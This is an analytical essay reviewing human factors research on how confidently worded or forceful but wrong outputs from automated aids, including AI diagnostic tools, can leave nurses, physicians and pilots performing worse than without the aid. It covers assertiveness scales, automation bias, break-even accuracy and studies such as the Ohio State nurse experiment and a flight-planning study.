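# Why Assertive but Misleading Automated Interjections Degrade Human Performance

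## What automated interjections are and how assertive they can be

An automated interjection is any output that an automated system introduces into a person's work. Examples include hospital alarms, cockpit warnings, pop-ups in prescribing programs and suggestions from AI assistants. Most help, or at least do no harm, but some are wrong. Since the 1990s, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have found that a wrong interjection can make a person perform worse than they would have alone. The size of this effect may depend on how forcefully the system presents the interjection.

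AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an imagined case on a surgical ward at night. The ward is understaffed and alarms go off constantly, most of them for nothing. An AI dashboard rates the patients' vital signs second by second to help the nurse tell which alarms matter. It tags one chart "low risk", and the nurse moves on to other patients. Minutes later, that patient's oxygen level plunges. The nurse stabilises the patient, then notices that the heart rate had been rising slowly for hours and that the algorithm had missed it.

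The dashboard only put a two-word label on a chart, without sounding a siren or locking the screen. But the nurse was trying to work out who needed help next, and used the label to decide before looking properly at the readings.

The label was misleading in the sense that it pointed towards a worse judgement or action than the situation called for. A label can mislead without anyone intending it and without stating anything false. "Low risk" might have been true as a statistic, since perhaps nineteen in twenty patients with those readings get through the night without trouble, but it still led the nurse away from one who didn't.

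Whether the label did any damage depends on the unaided baseline, which is how well the same kind of person does the same task without the automated aid. If a nurse with only the charts and the alarms would have caught the rising heart rate, the dashboard made things worse. If that nurse would also have missed it, the dashboard failed to help but did no harm.

*Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka in which 80 students did simulated flying tasks, keeping a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Some had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and the others had only the instruments. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Yet over all 100 events the aided students did better,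 with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68.

So the same aid raised average performance but lowered performance on the events it missed. A claim that an aid leaves people "worse than unaided" needs to specify which of these it means. The claim about misleading interjections concerns the cases the machine gets wrong, and leaves open whether the aid's benefits outweigh its harms overall.

### The scale of assertiveness

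Assertiveness is how strongly an interjection imposes on the person. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025), a set of fourteen design rules for machines that share work with people, includes a useful seven-level scale of assertiveness. The levels are listed here from least to most assertive.

| Level | What the system does | Example |
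|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Does nothing and shows nothing | A weather monitor stays blank while an airliner descends into a sudden downdraught |
| Displaying | Shows information without marking any of it as important | A screen shows a running trace of a patient's heart rate |
| Highlighting | Draws attention to some of the information | The trace turns red where the rate is rising |
| Recommending | Makes a suggestion, filters information or otherwise asserts an inference | A dashboard tags a chart "low risk" |
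| Interrupting | Breaks into the work and requires an acknowledgement | A doctor must click away a drug warning before going on |
| Hard stop | Blocks the work until some condition holds | An order form refuses a prescription until the doctor enters the patient's weight |
| Takeover | Takes control and acts without the user's input | Flight software pushes the aircraft's nose down against the pilots' efforts |

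Automation took over from the pilots in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. It kept pushing the nose down while they tried to override it. Jalaeian and colleagues use the case to argue that automation must always give way to the people responsible for it.

The order of the levels rests on judgement. Jalaeian and colleagues drew their rules from a review of 120 articles, then revised them after feedback from eight practitioners and from another thirteen who had tried the rules on actual designs. This is a reasonable way to test whether designers can understand and apply a rule, but it does not measure how well people perform at each level, and Jalaeian and colleagues call for empirical tests. They advise designers to use no more force than necessary, but the scale ranks systems by how forcefully they intervene, not by how much harm they cause.

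Jalaeian and colleagues count any technology that filters information or makes an inference as at least moderately assertive, including all AI and every other kind of computational analytics. They therefore rank a silent filter as more assertive than a number that turns red, which looks odd at first.

They assert this with little argument, but their definitions suggest a reason. A system that only displays information leaves the person to decide what matters, while one that filters has already made part of that decision, and the person works from the result. A nurse who sees all the readings can disagree with the machine about which ones count, but if the screen shows "low risk" instead, the nurse has to find the readings first. If the chart doesn't appear on the screen at all, the nurse has no reason to look for them.

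The rule and the table don't fit together perfectly. The table places highlighting below recommending, but highlighting can also rest on an inference, because something has to determine which numbers are important before the screen can colour them. Where highlighting belongs on the scale probably depends on how those numbers are chosen. It involves hardly any inference when a number turns red at a threshold the nurse set, but a good deal when an AI model picks which numbers to colour. By the rule, the model's highlighting belongs at least in the middle of the scale, even if the colour is subtle.

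### Delivery and wording

The seven levels also combine two different things. The system concludes more on the person's behalf as the levels rise from displaying to recommending, and its output becomes harder to ignore as they rise from interrupting to takeover. Rayo (2017), in *Designing for collaborative autonomy*, from which Jalaeian and colleagues adapted their scale, treats these as separate trends, with products making more sophisticated inferences and also stronger interjections.

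Neither trend covers how certain the output sounds. "This patient may be stable, but check the trend" and "This patient is stable" are both recommendations, and the scale ranks them equally, but they probably affect a tired nurse differently.

An interjection's assertiveness depends on its delivery and its wording, which can vary independently. Delivery is how hard the interjection is to ignore, including its loudness, its place on the screen, its timing and whether work can continue without a response. Wording is how certain it sounds. A pop-up that blocks the screen with "possible interaction, low confidence" has strong delivery but weak wording. A line of grey text in a side panel that reads "No interaction" is easy to ignore but sounds certain, and if it is wrong, it may well be the more dangerous of the two.

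Strong wording is justified when the source is right as often as the wording implies. This match between how confident a source sounds and how often it is right is called calibration. A system that marks a hundred predictions "90% sure" is well calibrated if about ninety come true, but its wording is too strong if only sixty do. Delivery has no equally simple standard, because how loud an alarm should be depends on the stakes as well as on how likely the alarm is to be right.

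Trust can be badly calibrated too, but it is a property of the person. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes overtrust as placing more trust in a system than its capabilities and reliability warrant. Overconfident wording could encourage overtrust, but so can a good reputation or a long run of good experience with the system, even if the wording is modest.

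### Four awkward cases

Someone asks a chatbot whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, and it gives a wrong answer worded with complete certainty. The answer is an interjection even though the person asked for it, because it enters their work and they continue from it. It doesn't interrupt anyone, so its delivery is about as weak as possible, and nearly all of its assertiveness is in the wording.

A silent filter is harder to classify by assertiveness because it makes no sound and shows no message. AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical nuclear control room in which a warning system puts critical alarms first and removes false or irrelevant ones. The system mislabels a gradual drop in coolant pressure as benign, and the engineer sees no sign of trouble. The shortened list of alarms is still an output, and it is very assertive in the sense that people can't ignore or overrule a removal they don't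 know about.

Compare the blank weather monitor in the table. The monitor failed to add a warning, whereas the filter took away one that the engineer would otherwise have had. Only the filter leaves the person with less information than the unaided baseline. (The blank monitor can still do harm, if the crew has stopped watching the weather for itself.)

Autocomplete is a milder case, a fairly unassertive recommendation. Grey text appears ahead of the cursor, and the writer or programmer can dismiss it by continuing to type. It requires no response, and its wording expresses neither certainty nor doubt. It influences people because it appears before they have finished working out their own version.

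An alarm can also be both loud and correct. Jalaeian and colleagues give the example of marathon runners, whose resting heart rates can be below the alarm thresholds of many hospitals, so that the alarm goes off constantly. Each alarm is accurate but irrelevant for this patient. Whether it misleads depends on what it leads the nurse to do. If it draws the nurse away from a sicker patient, or prompts treatment that the runner doesn't need, it is misleading because it points towards a worse action. If the nurse knows about the running and silences it, the alarm is merely a nuisance. A nuisance takes up attention, which is a different harm from bad guidance, and if a study combines the two, it will be hard to explain what went wrong.

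### Errors, bias and brittleness

A person makes a commission error by acting on a wrong automated cue. Pilots in a simulator made one when they followed an automated checklist's wrong advice to shut down the engine that was not on fire. An omission error is a failure to act because the automation gave no cue. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot on autopilot who lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert has sounded, although the altimeter shows the drift. By these definitions, the night nurse made a commission error by acting on the dashboard's cue and moving to the next bed. If the dashboard had been blank, moving on would have been an omission error.

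Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own effort to find and weigh information. This follows the classic 1998 definition by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who described automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". More recent writers often use the term more loosely. Romeo and Conti (2025), for example, define it in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. The older definition is more useful here because it specifies what people stop doing, and because it also covers cases in which the system is silent and recommends nothing.

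Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form of automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the cue without consulting contrary evidence that they could easily have checked. In the strong form, they know of the contrary evidence and follow the cue anyway. Both forms require that contrary evidence was available. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may therefore be showing automation bias if the instruments visibly disagree, but not if there is no contrary evidence within reach. They would also exclude errors that people make under an unreasonable workload, which might well excuse the nurse on the understaffed ward.

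A misleading interjection can do damage even when the person isn't biased, because a careful person with nothing else to go on will follow it too. Diligence doesn't protect them if the system has removed the contrary evidence, as the control-room filter did.

As for why systems give wrong cues in the first place, much of the answer is brittleness, the failure of an automated system in situations its designers did not anticipate. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, trace it to four sources:

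- The designers could not foresee every scenario.
- They deliberately used an oversimplified model of the task, to save money or time or because the technology allowed nothing better.
- They misjudged how their own system would behave in some situation.
- They failed to build correctly what they had designed.

Designers who deliberately simplify a model know that it is too simple, but they may not know where it will fail. The usual safeguard against all four is to have a person make the final decision, which works only if that person's judgement stays reasonably independent of the machine's output.

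### The argument in premises

The case against assertive but misleading interjections amounts to an argument that the safeguard can fail. It runs like this:

1. An interjection changes what a person attends to and considers.
2. Assertiveness strengthens that influence, whether or not the content is right.
3. People often cannot tell at the time which interjections mislead.
4. So a misleading, assertive interjection can push performance below the unaided baseline.

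Automated interjections are meant to influence people's decisions, but they can also influence how people understand the situation. In an experiment on flight planning, Smith and colleagues found that an early suggestion from the computer affected both how people assessed the situation and which solution they favoured.

The premise about assertiveness is more open to doubt. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, report that automation bias tends to increase when an aid recommends specific actions instead of supporting the person's analysis. An aid that tells the person what to do ("call the doctor") is a command display, while one that reports the state of the system or the world ("oxygen 88% and falling") is a status display. The finding supports the premise for the change from status to command displays, but doesn't show whether a louder alarm or a more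 confidently worded message has the same effect.

However, Jovchevski and colleagues point to research on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes discount its advice, even when it outperforms human judgement. People may therefore learn to ignore a system that is insistent and often wrong, which limits the damage from its bad advice but also wastes its good advice. So the premise is most plausible for systems that are usually right, because the trust people develop from their correct outputs extends to their rare errors.

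AI Frontiers reports that the nurses in its authors' studies did not reliably recognise when an AI's predictions were right or wrong. In Skitka's study, the experimenters told the students that the aid could err and that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave six wrong directives. If anything, the students were too sceptical, since they put the accuracy of the aid's directives at about 82 per cent on average, when it was really 94. They still followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

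Those students could have told which directives were wrong, because the gauges and the map showed it. "Cannot tell" is therefore too strong for some situations, where people don't check the evidence they have, or check it and defer to the machine anyway. This barely affects the argument, since the bad advice still gets through, but it greatly affects the remedy, because better evidence on the screen won't help someone who isn't looking at it.

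The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that the person would have done better alone. If the person would have made the same mistake anyway, a confident wrong answer from the machine doesn't change the outcome. The harm comes from cases that are easy for people but hard for the machine. AI Frontiers reports this pattern among the nurses, who handled some routine cases well without AI but misjudged them when shown a misleading prediction.

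Jalaeian and colleagues write that "highly assertive but misleading" interjections "can substantially degrade human performance". The three works they cite support this claim less strongly than the sentence suggests.

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2005), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, a theoretical chapter on how partners in a task coordinate, do say that careless signalling can degrade performance. Their example is of air traffic controllers who ask pilots for information in the middle of a checklist, which causes the pilots to leave out critical steps. These interruptions come from people rather than automation, and the requests are badly timed but not misleading. The next citation is to another theoretical chapter, by David Woods (1995), on how computer displays should represent the world behind them.

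The flight-planning experiment is the only empirical work of the three. It shows that a poor recommendation from a computer can strongly influence a person to make a poor decision. However, a recommendation is in the middle of the seven-level scale, and the claim is about highly assertive interjections. The claim may well be right, but establishing it would take experiments that compare performance under wrong advice with unaided performance, and that vary how assertively the advice is given.

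## When an automated aid leaves people worse off than no aid

An experiment on misleading automated aids needs some people to work without the aid, because a drop in performance after wrong advice doesn't by itself show that people would have done better with no aid. For example, a dashboard might highlight a patient's most important readings and also give a verdict, "low risk" or "high risk". Suppose nurses working alone classify 80 patients out of 100 correctly, and good highlighting raises that to 90. If the verdicts are wrong but the nurses ignore them, they stay at 90. If they drop to 80, the wrong verdicts have cancelled the benefit of the highlighting, but the nurses are no worse off than without the dashboard. If they drop to 60, the dashboard has made them worse at the job than they were without it.

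Only scores below 80 count as degradation in the strict sense. Researchers who never measure how the nurses do alone will see a fall from 90 either way, and won't know whether the dashboard did net harm.

Some alarming results don't include a comparison with unaided performance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Very experienced radiologists would presumably do better than 45.5% alone, but these figures only compare wrong advice with right advice, so they don't separate the harm done by a wrong suggestion from the loss of a good one.

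In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered alone and then again after seeing a language model's output. When the output was biased, their second answers often "remained unchanged or even declined". The study's odds ratio combines these two outcomes, but only a decline shows that the model did harm, so the unaided baseline doesn't help isolate that harm.

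### The nurse study

Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested a situation close to that of the nurse on the night ward. They published the experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 and described it in the AI Frontiers article that imagines that nurse. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed 10 historical intensive care cases as if they were monitoring the patients remotely.

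The screen always showed the patient's details, vital signs and lab results, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). The AI's contribution came in four configurations:

- no AI assistance
- a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- annotations that highlighted data relevant to the patient's condition
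- both the percentage and the annotations

On the seven-level scale of assertiveness, the annotations highlight and the percentage recommends. Nothing in the experiment interrupted anyone or blocked their work.

Participants rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the rest. Compared with having no AI, participants performed 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

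Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Adding them to the prediction made no significant difference, even though they sometimes showed data that didn't support it. Rayo told Ohio State University that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Putting the evidence next to a wrong prediction may therefore not be enough to make it safe.

The sample of 462 is large for this field, since most of the laboratory's earlier studies had 20 to 30 participants. But nearly all the participants were students, mostly undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses are too few to show separately how professionals respond. The analysis took account of clinical experience, and the AI Frontiers article argues that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. In Dratsch's study of radiologists, however,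 wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 37 percentage points among the most experienced readers and by 60 among the least experienced. This evidence doesn't settle the question, but experience probably offers some protection, though far from complete, at least in radiology.

### How performance can fall by more than 100%

Performing 120% worse sounds impossible, since nobody can get more than all of their answers wrong. The figure makes sense because the measure isn't a count of right answers. It is based on how well the nurses distinguished emergencies from non-emergencies, which amounts to a gap between two levels of concern. If D₀ is the gap without AI and D₁ is the gap with it, then:

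change in performance = (D₁ − D₀) / D₀

In a hypothetical example, nurses working without AI give emergencies an average concern rating of 7 and non-emergencies an average of 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8. A 100% fall closes it, leaving the nurses equally worried about patients who will be fine and patients who are about to collapse. A 120% fall changes it to −0.6, which means the nurses worry more about the non-emergencies. A hospital that sent help to the patients with the highest ratings would then, on average, send it to patients who don't need it.

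The reversal is small, though. At 96%, the low end of the reported range, the two groups are still barely in the right order. At 120%, the high end, the order is reversed, but the gap is only a fifth of its original size. So the worst predictions roughly eliminated the nurses' ability to tell the two groups apart, and in some configurations led them to slightly favor the wrong order. The nurses still did worse than without the aid, when they could tell the groups apart.

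The ratings also don't directly measure what happens to patients. A nurse who rates her concern too low may still notice that something is wrong when she walks past the bed ten minutes later.

### Testing people and machine together

Morey and his colleagues call their method Joint Activity Testing. The evaluators pick some cases where the machine does well, some where it is middling and some where it does badly. They have people work through the cases with and without the machine, and they report the results separately for each type of case.

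Evaluators more often test the algorithm alone, perhaps with a separate test of the people. In the nurse study, separate tests would have been reassuring, because the nurses and the algorithm had different weaknesses and each seemed able to compensate for the other's. Only testing them together showed that the algorithm's mistakes led the nurses to make mistakes too.

In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo describe measuring how well a person and a machine perform together as cases get more challenging, to predict how the pair will handle untested situations. This prediction is the most ambitious part of the method and the hardest to be confident about, because ten cases are a thin basis for extrapolation, and the situations that a brittle system's designers failed to anticipate may also surprise its evaluators. The more modest part, to include cases where the machine fails and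 not let averages hide the results, seems clearly right.

To see why averaging is a problem, suppose an aid gets 90 out of 100 cases right, and staff get 80 right on their own.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | 90 | 72 | 81 |
| Aid is wrong | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| All cases | 100 | 80 | 84 |

The bottom row favors buying the aid, because staff give four more correct answers with it. But in the ten cases where the aid is wrong, they go from getting most of them right to getting most of them wrong. Whether the aid is worth using depends on what those ten cases are. If the nine extra successes spare patients an unnecessary blood test and the five extra failures are missed heart attacks, the aid does far more harm than good. Skitka's students showed the same pattern in their simulated flying tasks.

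Joint testing is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on old data, as its inventors admit. They also warn against simply patching each failure a test uncovers, since no test finds every failure and a patch can introduce new ones. They would rather evaluations focus on helping people notice and recover from unexpected failures.

### Break-even accuracy

How often does an aid have to be right before it does more good than harm? Let p be the share of cases in which it is right. Let G be the gain over the unaided baseline when it is right, and L the loss when it is wrong. The average effect per case is:

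pG − (1 − p)L

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even accuracy:

p* = L / (G + L)

For the aid in the table, G is 10 percentage points (from 80% correct to 90%) and L is 50 (from 80% to 30%). Break-even accuracy is therefore 50/60, or about 83%. The aid is right 90% of the time, which is above break-even.

At the midpoints of the two ranges, the nurse study shows a gain of about 60 and a loss of about 108, so p* = 108/168, or about 64%. The ends of the ranges put p* between 59% and 69%.

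This is only an illustration, because the figures come from the AI's most correct and most misleading predictions. A prediction between those extremes would presumably help or harm the nurses' performance less. Being right 65% of the time is not a good enough reason for a hospital to approve an aid.

The formula also gives gains and losses equal weight. If a unit of loss matters three times as much as a unit of gain, L becomes 3L and the nurses' break-even rises from 64% to 84%. Where the aid's errors can kill people and its successes mostly save time, the weight on losses could be far higher than three.

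*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) also uses a simulation to calculate the minimum accuracy an aid needs. The model predicts reliance, the probability that a nurse follows the aid, from the aid's accuracy, the nurse's experience and the complexity of the task. It multiplies reliance by the share of cases in which the aid is wrong to get an error rate. For novices on complex tasks, the aid has to be right about 89% of the time to keep errors below 10%, and 78% of the time to keep them below 20%. For nurses with ten years' experience on simple tasks, the thresholds are 81% and 54%.

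These figures are higher than 64% but not directly comparable with it, because they are the accuracies needed to meet a chosen error target, regardless of how well the nurse would have done alone. The main version of the model assumes that a nurse who doesn't follow the aid is always right, so an aid can't help her, and any aid that ever makes a mistake will leave her worse off.

Tajima also tries a version in which the nurse can be wrong, and this one is more useful here. Write R for reliance, A for the aid's accuracy and c for the nurse's own accuracy. The error rate with the aid is:

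R(1 − A) + (1 − R)(1 − c)

Without the aid, the nurse's error rate is 1 − c. Subtracting the error rate with the aid shows that the aid reduces errors by R(A − c), which is positive only when A is greater than c. So for someone who follows the aid equally often whether it is right or wrong, the break-even accuracy is their own accuracy. An aid that is less accurate than its user can still help, but only if the user rejects its bad advice more often than its good advice. That requires spotting the aid's errors, which the nurses apparently couldn't do.

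The evidence behind the model is weaker than its size suggests. Tajima calibrated the model on nine data points from three randomised experiments with 3,502 participants in total. Participants were members of the public, recruited online, who used a machine-learning tool to predict whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again. Tajima measured reliance by how often participants' final answers matched the tool's. In one experiment, they matched 64% of the time when the tool was designed to be right half the time, and 66% of the time when it was designed to be right 80% of the time.

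Accuracy made little difference, but agreement isn't the same as reliance. On a yes-or-no question, someone who never looked at the aid's answer could easily agree with it half the time by chance. Tajima counts all of that agreement as reliance, so the model's thresholds are probably too strict. Tajima chose the effects of experience and complexity on theoretical grounds instead of estimating them from these data, and presents the thresholds as illustrative.

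### Medical experiments with wrong advice

Several medical experiments have compared how people perform with wrong automated advice and with no aid. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student worked through nine patient scenarios in a simulated prescribing program, and every scenario included one drug order that was clearly dangerous for that patient.

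In a third of the scenarios, the program gave a correct alert about the dangerous order. In another third, it missed the dangerous order and gave a false alert about a safe drug. The rest had no alerts, and the students knew that the program wasn't checking for errors. To get past an alert, a student had to remove the drug or give a reason for overriding it.

| Student's error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
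|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous order | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

When the program was wrong, students made both kinds of error much more often than they did without it. False alerts caused the larger increase. Students working unaided almost never withheld the safe drug, but nearly two-thirds did so when they saw a false alert.

The rise in missed orders is harder to interpret because the experiment can't separate two explanations. Students may have assumed that an order without an alert was safe. Or the false alert they got about another drug in the same scenarios may have convinced them that the program had already found the problem.

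For dangerous orders alone, break-even accuracy is only about 41%. The students missed half of these orders without help, so a correct alert could help them a lot and a missing one could do less harm. If withholding a safe drug counts as much as missing a dangerous order, break-even accuracy rises to about 67%. An aid can therefore look safe or unsafe depending on which of its errors the evaluator counts.

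Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge why patients had acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

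Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while the biased models lowered it by 11.3 (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5). Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used. With heatmaps, the biased models still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and the difference heatmaps made wasn't statistically significant. Some of the heatmaps highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

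The loss is much smaller than in the prescribing study, perhaps because a biased model isn't always wrong. An 85-year-old with respiratory failure may well have pneumonia. For the same reason, the result of the break-even formula means something different here. A gain of 2.9 and a loss of 11.3 give about 80%, which is the share of cases that would have to come from the standard model instead of a biased one to break even. It doesn't directly measure how often either model is right.

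Wrong advice had a similar effect on wound assessment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, Tajima's review of AI in medical education, describes an experiment in which Kücking and colleagues asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge whether wounds showed maceration, a softening of the skin by moisture. The review reports that correct AI advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by ten, while incorrect advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

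Language models raise a further difficulty because researchers often let them make their own mistakes instead of planting errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked alone, and the others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The other two formats, a plain answer and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, led to smaller gains that weren't statistically significant.

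When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, between 25% and 80% of the radiologists' answers matched it, depending on the format and on whether the explanation was correct. The ranked list produced the most matches. Some of the radiologists would have made the same mistake without GPT-4, so the 80% overstates the share it misled. Hard cases are difficult for both radiologists and language models, and both may well make the same errors on them.

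Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured this by having thirteen Spanish family physicians carry out 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In a randomly chosen part of these, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened in and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, the assistant ran in the background where the physician couldn't see it, so the researchers could check how often physicians made the same mistakes as the assistant when they hadn't seen its suggestions.

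People who didn't see the wrong suggestion still gave the same wrong answer 38.8% of the time, compared with 55.8% when it was visible. More than two-thirds of the apparent deference to the machine would therefore have happened without it. The remaining 17 percentage points might be due to the machine's influence, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (P = .09).

Overall, the assistant helped. Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% of those without. But the comparison group couldn't use reference works or other outside help, as physicians normally can, and the authors' listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant. Of these studies, this one is closest to how people now use AI in a consultation, but it is also the least conclusive about harm.

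Both language-model studies used models that are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models presumably make fewer diagnostic mistakes, which raises p. But L won't necessarily shrink, and it could grow if people check a better model less carefully.

### Do simulated cases exaggerate the harm?

All of these experiments used simulated consultations or written cases, and people may behave differently with a real patient. Participants might assume that the experimenter wouldn't give them bad advice, and their mistakes harm no patients. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in their study had no consequences and that they can't tell from it how large the effect is in clinics.

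The worry about trust applies to some studies more than others. Dratsch's radiologists had good reason to trust the system, because the researchers had it give ten correct suggestions in a row to establish its credibility before any wrong ones appeared. The prescribing students had much less reason to trust their alerts, but most of them still followed the false ones. Their instructions warned that the alerts were occasionally incorrect and told them to always check the drug reference in the program, and to believe the reference if the two disagreed.

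A student who doesn't bother to look things up will do badly with or without alerts, so low stakes don't by themselves create a difference between the aided and unaided groups. They could widen a difference, however, if people who care little about the outcome take a shortcut whenever the aid provides one. Some of the measured harm may well come from this.

Other features of the experiments probably make the harm look smaller than it would be in practice. The alerts were wrong in half of the prescribing scenarios that had them, and half of Jabbour's AI cases came from biased models. That much bad advice ought to make people suspicious. A doctor whose software has been right for months has less reason to check it, and Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that highly accurate automation makes automation bias worse. The Spanish physicians also worked at home in a quiet room, with no patients waiting.

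Trust in real systems isn't always high. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study about software that interprets electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), most of the clinicians distrusted the software they had, and some had learned in medical school to ignore it. An experiment with an impressive new AI product could easily overstate how much clinicians like these would heed a machine.

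Software that diagnoses heart rhythm disorders has misled doctors treating real patients. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined primary care records from a Swedish region, where the software had diagnosed one of these two disorders in 988 patients. It was wrong about 89 of them. The doctors failed to correct 36 of these errors, and 12 patients ended up on unnecessary anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites another study in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of such false diagnoses.

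Neither study had an unaided comparison, so neither can strictly prove that the aid made performance worse. Some of the Swedish doctors might have misread the recordings on their own, though they seem unlikely to have found a non-existent rhythm disorder in all 36 patients. They left about 40% of the software's false diagnoses uncorrected, whereas the students accepted 64% of the false drug alerts. The tasks are too different to compare closely, but the lower rate among the doctors is consistent with experiments somewhat exaggerating a real problem.

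## How a suggestion changes what people consider

Bad advice can lead someone to a worse answer even if they don't copy it. It may affect which options they think of, which data they look at and what they accept as a reason to reject an option. They can then think hard for themselves and still make the same mistake as the machine.

The most detailed evidence for this comes from the flight-planning experiment that Jalaeian and colleagues cite for their claim about assertive interjections. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes how 30 airline pilots used the system, including what individual pilots did and said.

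### Three versions of one program

Airline crews often change their route in flight because of storms, closed runways or medical emergencies. Layton and colleagues built a program that showed an aircraft's route on a map of the United States, with current and forecast weather. A second screen listed the altitude and turbulence for each leg, and compared arrival times and fuel for up to four routes.

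The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each used one of three versions of the program, with ten pilots per version:

- Sketching: the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the program calculated the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes.
- Constraints: the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation, and ask for the shortest route within them.
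- Automatic: the pilot had both of these tools, and the program also displayed a route of its own at the start. This route avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation.

The automatic suggestion was an orange line on the map, next to the original route in green. The experimenters told the pilots which constraints the suggestion was based on, and that they could accept either route or develop their own. This wasn't very assertive, and it counts as a recommendation on the seven-level scale. But the suggestion was there from the start, before the pilots had looked at the weather.

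All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order while thinking aloud. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the computer's route or one that went the same way around the weather.

| Case | Choice counted | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | The computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | A northern route, as the computer suggested | 6 | 9 | 10 |
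| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | The computer's eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | A northern route, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |

### What a finished route leaves out

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms too tall to fly over blocked the original route. All 30 pilots went north of the storms but differed in how much room they left. The computer's route passed close to the edge of the forecast storm, and 18 of the 20 pilots who could get routes from the computer chose it. Six of the ten sketching pilots stayed further north.

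Layton and colleagues trace this difference to a single navigation point. Pilots sketching their own routes had to choose each leg in turn, and at this point they had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or continue around the storm. To decide, they zoomed in and saw how close the turn came to the bad weather, which prompted some to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go."

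The pilots who received a complete route never had to make that decision. Most checked the route on the national map, where it looked fine, and accepted it. They had the same weather data as the sketching pilots and mostly opened the same displays. The one clear difference was that all ten sketching pilots displayed the jet routes (the fixed airways between navigation points), compared with five of the automatic group. So the suggestion removed a step that would have given the pilots a reason to look closely, although it didn't hide any information.

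The researchers made a similar oversight. They had predicted that automatic suggestions might make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but didn't realise this would matter in Case 1. They write that they had "unintentionally mimicked" the pilots in the automatic group.

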